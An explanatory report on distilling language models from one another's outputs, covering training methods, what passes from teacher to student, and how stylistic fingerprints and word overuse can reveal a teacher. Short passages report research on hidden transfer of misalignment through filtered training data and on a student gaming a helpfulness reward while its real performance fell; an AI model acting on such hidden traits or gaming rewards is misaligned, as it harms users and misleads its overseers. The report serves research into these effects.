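# Training one language model on another's outputs, and whether its vocabulary reveals the source

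## What distillation is and what there is to detect

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers devised it to make models smaller. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, credits the method to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 generated synthetic data with a large model and trained a compact one on it. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained the student to approximate the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the possible answers. Today attention centers on distillation between large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose outputs include prose, code and worked solutions to problems.

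Each of these models uses some words, phrases and sentence patterns measurably more often than other models do, and these habits make up its stylistic fingerprint. If a student picks up its teacher's habits, an outsider could in principle work out from the student's writing which model's outputs it was trained on. This possibility drew wide interest in 2025 and 2026, when American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. How much an outsider can learn this way depends on how a language model produces text.

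### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A random draw from those probabilities picks the next token, the token joins the text, and the computation starts again. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula. If z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

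P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

In an invented case, only three words could come next, and the model gives "crucial" a score of 2, "central" 1 and "major" 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, "crucial" rises to 87%. A second model that gives "crucial" a score of 1 but is otherwise identical writes the word 42% of the time at a temperature of 1. No single sentence would tell the two models apart, since both often write "crucial" and often write something else. Over thousands of sentences, the difference in rates becomes clear, and a fingerprint is made of many such small differences.

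The scores depend on the model's parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch developers adjust the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, describes corpora of several trillion words, much of it from the internet, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). A pretrained model continues a text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

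The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further to reproduce example responses to prompts. The prediction task is the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is much smaller and more carefully chosen. Reinforcement learning usually follows, sometimes after preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of being given texts to copy, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

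Distillation mostly happens during supervised fine-tuning, because that stage trains on example responses and a strong model can write millions of them. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, cite OLMo 2, an openly documented model whose developers fine-tuned it on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whatever a student picks up from its teacher then goes through all later training, some of which a third party may do after the model's first release. Someone examining the model often has only the final version.

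### What passes from teacher to student

If a student's developers can read the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match all of them, which in the invented example are 67% for "crucial", 24% for "central" and 9% for "major". Probabilities used this way are called soft labels. If the developers have only the finished text, they know only that the teacher wrote "crucial" at this point, which is a hard label. A soft label gives more information per token because it also shows how likely the teacher was to write "central" or "major". To learn as much from hard labels, the developers would have to ask the teacher to continue the same text many times and count how often it chose each word.

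Researchers call training with access to the teacher's probabilities or internal workings white-box distillation, and training on its text alone black-box distillation. The standard black-box approach, according to *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. It can work very well. *KDFP* notes that Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models, were made by black-box distillation.

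Many recent models also write a step-by-step reasoning trace before they answer, in which they restate the problem, try an approach, check it and abandon it if it fails. A trace is more useful to a distiller than the answer alone because the student can train on the method as well as the result.

Distillation does not give the distiller the teacher model itself. Someone who steals a model's weights has all its abilities and can modify it at will, whereas a distiller still needs a model of their own to train. Toner told the Senate committee that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development, chiefly the making of training data, but that nobody can use it to steal a whole model.

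### What an outside customer receives

How much a distiller can collect depends on how the owner makes the teacher model available. If the model is open-weight, meaning its owner publishes the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, read the probability of every token and see any reasoning it writes. The strongest commercial models are closed, and customers reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send a prompt and get a response.

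A model queried through an API returns text, but only sometimes the token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tested the models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 of them, and found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. Several of those endpoints served open-weight models, which a distiller can run without the service. Among the large closed providers, Anthropic has never returned probabilities and Google returns at most the top 20, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*. Google may now be returning them for fewer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, one customer reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had supplied them. According to OpenAI's developer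 guide *Using GPT-5.4*, probabilities are available only when reasoning is switched off.

Providers restrict access to the reasoning trace even more tightly. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Customers get a summary written by a different model, and on most recent models they get it only if they ask. A request that tries to draw the internal reasoning into the answer may be refused, with the label "reasoning_extraction". Google and OpenAI also return only the final answer by default and a summary on request, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, for GPT-5.5. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that users can read the raw trace of that open-weight model, but that OpenAI's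 hosted models will not offer it for the time being.

A company that distils a competitor's closed model ordinarily works from hard labels, usually without the full reasoning. *SODA* (2026), a paper on black-box methods, treats this as normal for anyone distilling GPT-5 or Claude. An investigator who suspects that a closed model is the student faces the same restrictions. If the suspected student is open-weight, as DeepSeek's models are, the investigator can read its probabilities directly and so has much more evidence.

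### An ordinary practice and a disputed one

None of these restrictions apply when a laboratory distils its own model, which laboratories do routinely. Google makes its Gemini Flash models, which are fast and cheap to run, by distilling larger Gemini models. Academics distil commercial models for research, and Toner reports that most people in the field accept this so long as the researchers are not building a commercial rival. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities, but it also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026) reports that American security agencies, in a joint advisory, accepted distillation as useful in research and objected to what they called malicious extraction on an industrial scale by companies based in China.

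The dispute is over training on a competitor's outputs. The large providers' terms forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the activity they reported as a breach of those terms. The training procedure alone does not distinguish permitted cases from disputed ones. A Gemini Flash model is a student in the same technical sense as a model covertly trained on Claude. The cases differ in who owns the teacher and what the owner allowed. Evidence that a model had some teacher therefore does little to establish a breach, and the accuser has to show which teacher it was.

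### Which model wrote it, and which model taught it

It is easy to confuse the question of which model wrote a text with the question of which models' outputs the writer was trained on. If OLMo 2 writes an essay, OLMo 2 is the author, but GPT-4o is one of the models whose outputs it was trained on. This report calls the first question "authorship" and uses "attribution" to mean naming the teacher.

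Programs can identify which family of models wrote a text very accurately under good conditions. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that learns how likely each family is to produce a given text, then picks the family with the highest probability. It chose correctly among five families 99.7% of the time on texts of the same kinds as its training data. Accuracy fell to 74% when both the subject matter and the model versions were new to it.

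Ko and colleagues then trained ATLAS on only three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and gave it texts by Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. ATLAS assigned 85.2% of them to Claude. Because ATLAS could only choose among those three families, this result means that Kimi's prose is more like Claude's than like that of GPT or Gemini. Moonshot may have trained the model on Claude's outputs. Text by Claude may also have reached Moonshot's training data without deliberate distillation, through the public web or purchased data, which the field calls contamination. Or the two companies may have arrived at a similar style by training on similar material. Ko and colleagues do not assume that any distillation took place.

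The suspicion of distillation has some support. When Ko and colleagues ran the same test on six students with known teachers, ATLAS identified the right teacher every time, attributing between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to it. But inferring a teacher from resemblance also requires knowing how often models without that teacher look the same. The comparison has only two models with no reported distillation from the three families, Falcon3-7B-Instruct and Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct. For 68.2% and 74.6% of their texts respectively, none of the three families fitted better than a neutral baseline, compared with at most 0.4% for Kimi-K2.6 and the six other recent models in the test. Because the two comparison models are small and date from 2024, they are a poor guide to how a large 2026 model would score if it had never had a teacher.

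A failure to find a teacher is no more conclusive. Attribution methods compare a student with a candidate pool, the investigator's list of possible teachers, and some abstain (return no name) when the evidence favours none of them. Jang and colleagues take abstention to mean only that the current evidence supports no candidate. One of the candidates may still have supplied training responses at an earlier stage, and later training may have removed the traces.

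### Where the evidence can lie

Evidence about a model's teacher can come from the student's behaviour, marks in the teacher's text, or the teacher's account records. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers all three in its survey of earlier work.

The student's behaviour is the only one of these that anyone can examine. An investigator gives the suspected student and the candidate teachers the same prompts and compares their responses. Jang and colleagues do this with text alone. Rawat and colleagues use token probabilities, testing whether the student assigns higher probability to a candidate's outputs than an earlier version of the student did. They found the probabilities unreliable without the earlier version, partly because some teachers' outputs are easy for any model to predict. Both methods show only that the models resemble each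 other, so the investigator still has to rule out causes other than distillation.

A provider can watermark its model's outputs by slightly biasing the choice of words, in a way that readers will not notice but a statistical test can detect. If a competitor trains a student model on enough of this text, the student's own writing may show the same bias. A watermark is stronger evidence than an accidental habit of style, because no other developer would produce the same pattern by chance. It does not help with outputs released before the provider began marking them, and Rawat and colleagues cite work in which further training weakened or removed the watermark. It also does not show whether the competitor collected the text deliberately or the text entered its training data through contamination.

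Only the provider holds the account records, which include the prompts, payment details, internet addresses and technical data attached to each request. Anthropic relied on such records when it named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026, and outsiders cannot check them unless the provider releases them. Unlike the other evidence, these records can show who collected a model's outputs, when, and in what quantity, even if the student's prose bears no trace of the teacher. They don't cover what the collector did with the text afterwards, which happened on machines the provider cannot inspect.

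## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

Some distillation methods require the teacher's probabilities for every token, others its finished text, and others only its judgments of text that came from somewhere else.

### Soft labels

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on the teacher's probabilities because even the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. The correct label alone doesn't show the student which mistakes are more reasonable.

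Many of these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature, which evens them out. Both models' scores go through the softmax at the same temperature T, which gives token i a probability p_i under the teacher and q_i under the student. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's:

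KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Hinton and colleagues write the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the divergence only by an amount that does not depend on the student.

Suppose again that only "crucial", "central" and "major" could come next, and that the teacher scores them 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the teacher's probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose a student also scores "crucial" at 4 but swaps the other two scores, giving "central" 0 and "major" 2. If the distiller has only a text in which the teacher wrote "crucial", it can't distinguish this student from the teacher, because both give that word a probability of 0.87 at temperature 1.

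With soft labels the error counts. The divergence is 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.15 at temperature 2. A higher temperature also shrinks the adjustments that training makes, by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by T² to compensate, which turns 0.15 into 0.62. The mistake about the two less likely words therefore weighs about three times as much at the higher temperature. Where the correct answer y is known, they add the ordinary loss for it at temperature 1, usually with a small weight. With α as the weight on the soft labels, the whole loss is

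L = α T² KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α)(−ln q_y)

Hinton and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits. A small network trained in the normal way made 146 errors on the test images, and a larger network made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74 errors. They then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training set. After they corrected one number, the small network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

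This method needs the teacher's scores for the whole vocabulary at every position in the training text. In practice, that limits the teacher to a company's own models and open-weight ones. The method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

### Finished text

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed a way to distil from finished text in order to shrink translation systems. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, since a wrong word early in a translation leads to further errors. Summing over every possible sentence is infeasible, so they used only the teacher's most probable translation, or the closest they could find. The teacher translates every sentence in the training set, and the student trains on those translations with the ordinary loss, −ln p(text), as if people had written them.

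A single translation is a crude substitute for the teacher's whole distribution. For German and English, it accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Even so, the best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. It also scored 4.2 points higher on BLEU, which rates overlap with human translations out of 100, than a model of the same size trained without a teacher. In that comparison, both models chose the most likely next word at each step.

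Kim and Rush also note that a distiller could sample sentences from the teacher at random instead of taking the most probable one. The loss then averages out, over many samples, to the full sentence-level objective:

L = E_{t∼q} [−ln p(t | s)]

Here s is the prompt, t is a text drawn from the teacher's distribution q, and p is the student's probability for t. (In Kim and Rush's notation q is the teacher and p the student, the reverse of the notation above.) The loss is lowest when the student gives each text the same probability as the teacher does. Responses bought from a commercial chatbot are normally random samples from the teacher's distribution. If the teacher writes "crucial" in 67% of the places where it could, training on enough of its text pushes the student towards 67%. The loss does not separate the content of the teacher's text from its style, so a fingerprint can pass to the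 student without anyone intending it.

### Instruction data

For a chat model, the training texts are pairs of an instruction and a response. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs written by people and prompted the teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to write similar instructions and then answer them. This produced 52,000 pairs for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100.

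In a blind comparison on everyday requests such as emails and social media posts, the student model, Alpaca, won 90 times and its teacher won 89. Alpaca's five student authors were the judges. The result shows that Alpaca could follow instructions about as well as its teacher on that sort of request, but not how much else it could do. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI already banned training competing models on its models' outputs.

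### Reasoning traces

In 2025, distillers turned to reasoning traces. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) attributes the change to the release of models with visible traces, such as early versions of Gemini's thinking mode, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The loss is the same as for any finished text, but the examples now run to thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model in this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company sampled several responses to each problem from a version of R1 partway through its training, kept only the correct ones, and dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly mathematics and code. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other general requests. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek then used the data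 to fine-tune six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 processor-hours, or about $10,000 at rental prices, not counting the much larger cost of building the teacher.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how little data this kind of training needs. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them and show its reasoning. They discarded every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve and picked 1,000 from the rest, spread across 50 subjects and weighted towards those with long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave much worse results, and using all 59,000 brought no substantial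 gain.

Only 53.6% of the selected traces reached the correct answer, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. Guha and colleagues also found, in more than 1,000 experiments on building training sets, that none of their methods for filtering out bad answers gave a significant improvement. Students seem to learn a way of working from these examples more than particular solutions. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the later version s1.1 replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1.

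Developers now also use distillation to train agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. Each training example is a record of a whole task. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 such records from GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model. They also compared five teachers on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the benchmarks but was the worst teacher. Guha and colleagues had seen the same pattern with reasoning traces, where QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower. OpenAI's models do not return their raw reasoning, so the GPT-5.3-Codex records may have shown less of how the model solved the tasks, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

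### Training on the student's own writing

A student trained only on the teacher's text can do badly when it has to continue its own, because a mistake the teacher would not make puts it in a position that none of its training examples cover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies probabilities for the next token at each point. Training then reduces the divergence between the two models on the text the student produces. Many versions reverse the divergence to KL(q ‖ p), which penalises the student most for writing things to which the teacher gives very low probability.

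Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the computing time used by on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on its teacher's responses scored 55.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 processor-hours. Using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 processor-hours.

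This standard form needs the teacher's probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adapts it for teachers that return only text. The method trains a separate model to distinguish the teacher's responses from the student's, and rewards the student when that model classifies its response as the teacher's. Because training explicitly aims for resemblance to the teacher, one would expect style to transfer especially well.

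### The teacher as grader or task writer

A distiller can also use a strong model without training on any of its prose. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3 compares answers with a reference solution and marks them correct or incorrect, and DeepSeek-V2.5 writes programs that generate test cases for 7,655 competitive programming problems. Muennighoff and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade answers and sort questions by subject. Raoof and colleagues kept the tasks to which GPT-5 gave the longest answers, which raised the student's scores by about 3 percentage points compared with choosing tasks at random.

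When the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the student generates the responses itself, and training reinforces those the grader scores highly. The student takes on the grader's standards, including its faults. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when a model scored responses for helpfulness, the reward kept rising during training while the student's performance on programming contests fell. It is harder to predict how much of the grader's own wording the student will pick up, since the student never trains on it directly. An investigator looking for the grader's phrases could therefore miss this kind of use.

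### How much ability a student gains

Early evidence was discouraging. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, collected from public websites and chat servers without querying OpenAI. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than before fine-tuning on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and some did worse. The raters had responded to confident, well-organised prose, and most lacked the expertise or time to notice that it was often wrong.

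The student models improved when their training data matched the test. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and training on these closed much of the gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that distillation could copy a narrow skill but that broad ability came from pretraining.

The 2025 and 2026 results in the table below look very different from the 2023 ones. All scores are percentages, and each "before" score is the model's score before fine-tuning.

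| Source | Student and teacher | Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | LLaMA 13B, ChatGPT | General conversations | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 |
| Gudibande and colleagues | LLaMA 13B, ChatGPT | 6,000 matched questions | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, Gemini | 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
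| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, QwQ-32B | 1.2 million traces | AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 69.0 |
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, QwQ-32B | 1.2 million traces | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, QwQ-32B | 1.2 million traces | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3 32B, GLM-4.7 | 100,000 agent records | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 29.1 | 54.0 |
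| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3 32B, GLM-4.7 | 100,000 agent records | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.5 | 26.2 |

Small tests exaggerate some of these differences. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues' student went from solving 8 of them to solving 15. It solved 17 when they made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Gemini, its teacher, solved 18. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 72.6% on the same test, against 79.8% for R1 itself. The gains are too large and too consistent across tests to be noise.

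DeepSeek's training set was almost 30 times as large, in tokens, as the largest one Gudibande and colleagues used in 2023, and its examples included the working as well as the answer. The student models were also better to begin with, as Gudibande and colleagues had said distillation would require. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as part of its own research, argues that 1,000 examples can be enough only because the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained model.

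The fall on Humanity's Last Exam fits this explanation, because the exam's questions are extremely specialised and careful working doesn't help a model that lacks the relevant facts. Distillation from reasoning traces seems to pass on methods far better than knowledge, much as the 2023 paper found for factual questions. Distillers can therefore gain most in mathematics and programming, which depend heavily on method.

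For smaller models, distillation also tends to beat reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects the developers' own comparisons. A distilled DeepSeek model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning. The gap was much narrower at the French company Mistral, 60.71 against 58.91.

Distillation and reinforcement learning also work well in sequence. Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning for agent tasks directly to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its average score on three benchmarks rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. Fine-tuning on a teacher's records first raised the same model's score to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7%. A weak model rarely completes a task, so it gets too few rewards to learn from. A modest amount of distillation lets it complete enough tasks to keep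 improving without the teacher. It is therefore hard to say how much of a finished model's ability came from distillation, and results from students this small do not show how much it contributed to a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### Tone, refusals and working habits

Gudibande and colleagues also measured how much of ChatGPT's style their students had taken on. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, the student did so 81% of the time, nearly matching the 83% agreement between two separate ChatGPT answers to the same question. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because its teacher, text-davinci-003, wrote short answers.

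Student models also picked up ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT avoids toxic language and declines some requests, and the student models trained by Gudibande and colleagues became less toxic as their training data grew, without separate safety training. This saves a developer money, because the teacher's owner has already paid for the careful examples. But the student may also refuse requests for reasons its developer never chose.

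What a model says about itself also depends on its training examples. DeepSeek included what it calls "self-cognition" examples among its general examples, and the distilled students trained on the same set. If a developer leaves in the teacher's remarks about its own name or maker, the student may repeat them as its own.

Some features of a teacher's style come from deliberate choices by its developers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without human examples, tended to write "we" in its traces or avoid the first person. DeepSeek thought users would prefer a more personal voice, so its annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style and a language model rewrote many more to match. As a result, R1 uses "I" more often, and any model trained on R1's traces is trained on that style too.

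A student model can pick up its teacher's patterns of action as well as its writing style. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents by the order in which they searched, edited and tested code. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, was a Qwen model fine-tuned on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both it and its teacher were unusually likely to run a test immediately after creating a file. Oderinwale measured the distance between their patterns of action at 0.25, about half the distance between other pairs of agents. Their shared software framework could account for some of the similarity, but most of the other agents used it too. Such habits are useful to an investigator only if they last. Jang and colleagues found that a teacher's grammatical patterns survived later training in the students they examined.

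### Traits that leave no visible trace

In all these cases, someone reading the training data could see what the student would learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case where this is impossible. They instructed a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything other than numbers in the required format and trained a copy of the original GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

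The same thing happened with other animals and with more serious traits. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They then had it write step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems and kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of bad intent. The student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, while the original model gave none. The preference for owls did not appear when the researchers put the number lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them, so the lists do not seem to contain a hidden message that a model can read.

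Transfer depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Training on the teacher's numbers did not reliably affect the student when one was GPT-4.1 nano and the other was Qwen, in either direction. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, and an OpenAI developer said those two models share a starting point.

The mathematics gives a reason for this condition. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and that a small amount of training, or an equivalent change, shifts the teacher's parameters by Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately JΔ, where J is the matrix that records how the output responds to each parameter. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, using a squared-error loss, changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step.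 The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can never be negative. Whatever the input, imitation moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, not at all. The input can be a list of numbers, and the shift Δ can hold a love of owls. If the student starts from different parameters, Δ has no particular meaning for it and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, and they reproduced the effect in a small image classifier. A student that trained only on the teacher's extra outputs for images of random noise, outputs with no connection to any digit, went on to classify more than half of the handwritten digits in a test correctly.

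This kind of hidden transfer is most worrying for a company that distils its own models, since its teachers and students often share a base. Filtering the training data would not reliably remove an unwanted trait. A company that covertly distils a competitor's model almost always starts from its own base, so hidden transfer is much less likely. What its model learns from the teacher should mostly be visible in the text, in words and sentence patterns that a reader can count.

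## The favourite words of each model and how they are measured

Juzek and Ward (2024) report in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* that "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in PubMed, a public database of biomedical abstracts, in 2020, before chatbots became popular, and 14.38 times per million in the first months of 2024. A sudden rise does not prove that chatbots caused it. "Omicron" rose steeply over the same years because of the COVID-19 variant, and "mash" rose tenfold although ChatGPT does not overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore looked for words whose rise had no explanation in science or world events. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts from summaries of 10,000 published ones, and checked which of the words it used significantly more often than the human writers had. Twenty-one words passed both tests, including "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores".

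### Measuring one word

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They estimate how common a word would have been if its earlier trend had continued, and compare that with how common it actually was. Their data are 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024, and a word's frequency is the share of a year's abstracts that contain it. For 2024, the expected frequency q comes from the frequencies in 2021 and 2022:

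q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 · max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

They leave out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it. If p is the frequency observed in 2024, the two measures of overuse are

r = p / q and δ = p − q

Suppose a word appears in 0.10% of abstracts in 2021 and 0.12% in 2022. Its expected frequency for 2024 is 0.12% + 2 × 0.02% = 0.16%. If it appears in 0.80% of the 2024 abstracts, the ratio r is 5 and the gap δ is 0.64 percentage points. A common word that is expected to appear in 40% of abstracts and appears in 45% has an r of only 1.1 but a δ of 5 points, so r picks out rare words and δ picks out common ones.

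For "delves", r was 28.0, meaning the word appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as the trend predicted. For "potential", δ was 0.052, meaning 5.2 percentage points more abstracts contained the word than predicted. By combining many such words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. They found 454 excess words in the 2024 abstracts, of which 379 were style words, mostly verbs. The pandemic produced 190 at its peak in 2021, nearly all related to the subject matter, such as "remdesivir".

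The measured rise in a word's use depends on the baseline. Juzek and Ward found that "delves" rose about 68-fold, counting every occurrence and comparing 2024 directly with 2020. Kobak and colleagues found a ratio of 28, counting the abstracts that contained the word and comparing the result with a projection from 2021 and 2022.

Such words in an abstract don't identify a model, because the text may have passed through any of several chatbots, or through none if its author has picked up the words. Pew Research Center found these words more than twice as common on web pages in early 2026 as in early 2023. To find one model's favourite words, researchers have to make that model write and compare the result with human text on the same subjects.

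### Why models overuse certain words

The simplest explanation is that the words were common in the model's training data. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so Juzek and Ward checked scientific preprints, news text and Wikipedia. The 21 words were far more common in ChatGPT-3.5's output than in any of these sources. Juzek and Ward also tested a suggestion that "delve" came from Nigerian English or another variety spoken by the people who rate chatbot answers, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. This test is weak because the collections hold only about a million words for most varieties, too few to measure a word that occurs less than once per million. Juzek and Ward still suspect that training data has some influence.

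There is better evidence for the effect of the later stages of training. Meta publishes its Llama models in two versions, one only pretrained and one trained further to be useful as an assistant. The two share an architecture, so a difference in vocabulary must come mainly from the later training. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave both versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts and had them write the rest. The pretrained version used "underscore" 4.3 times per million words and the further-trained version 124.9 times. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, but the lower rate reflects only one or two occurrences in about two million words, so the exact multiple is unreliable. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had named as typical of AI, 28 were more frequent in the further-trained version.

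The pattern extends to grammar. Reinhart and colleagues found that models write present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people do, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* The differences from human writing were largest in models with this later training.

Juzek and Ward suspected that models get their favourite words from the part of later training that relies on human judgment. In this part, raters pick the better of two responses, and a separate reward model often learns to predict their choices. If raters slightly favour certain words, the language model will learn to use them.

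Juzek and Ward's first experiment, in their 2024 paper, was inconclusive. About 200 participants in India chose between abstracts with and without the 21 words, and showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the other version, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. For the second experiment, Juzek and Ward had Llama write many versions of each abstract and removed any that contained "delve" or other notorious words. They then paired the version with the most of Llama's favourite words with the version that had the fewest. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless participants. The participants chose the version with more of Llama's favourite words 52.4% of the time.

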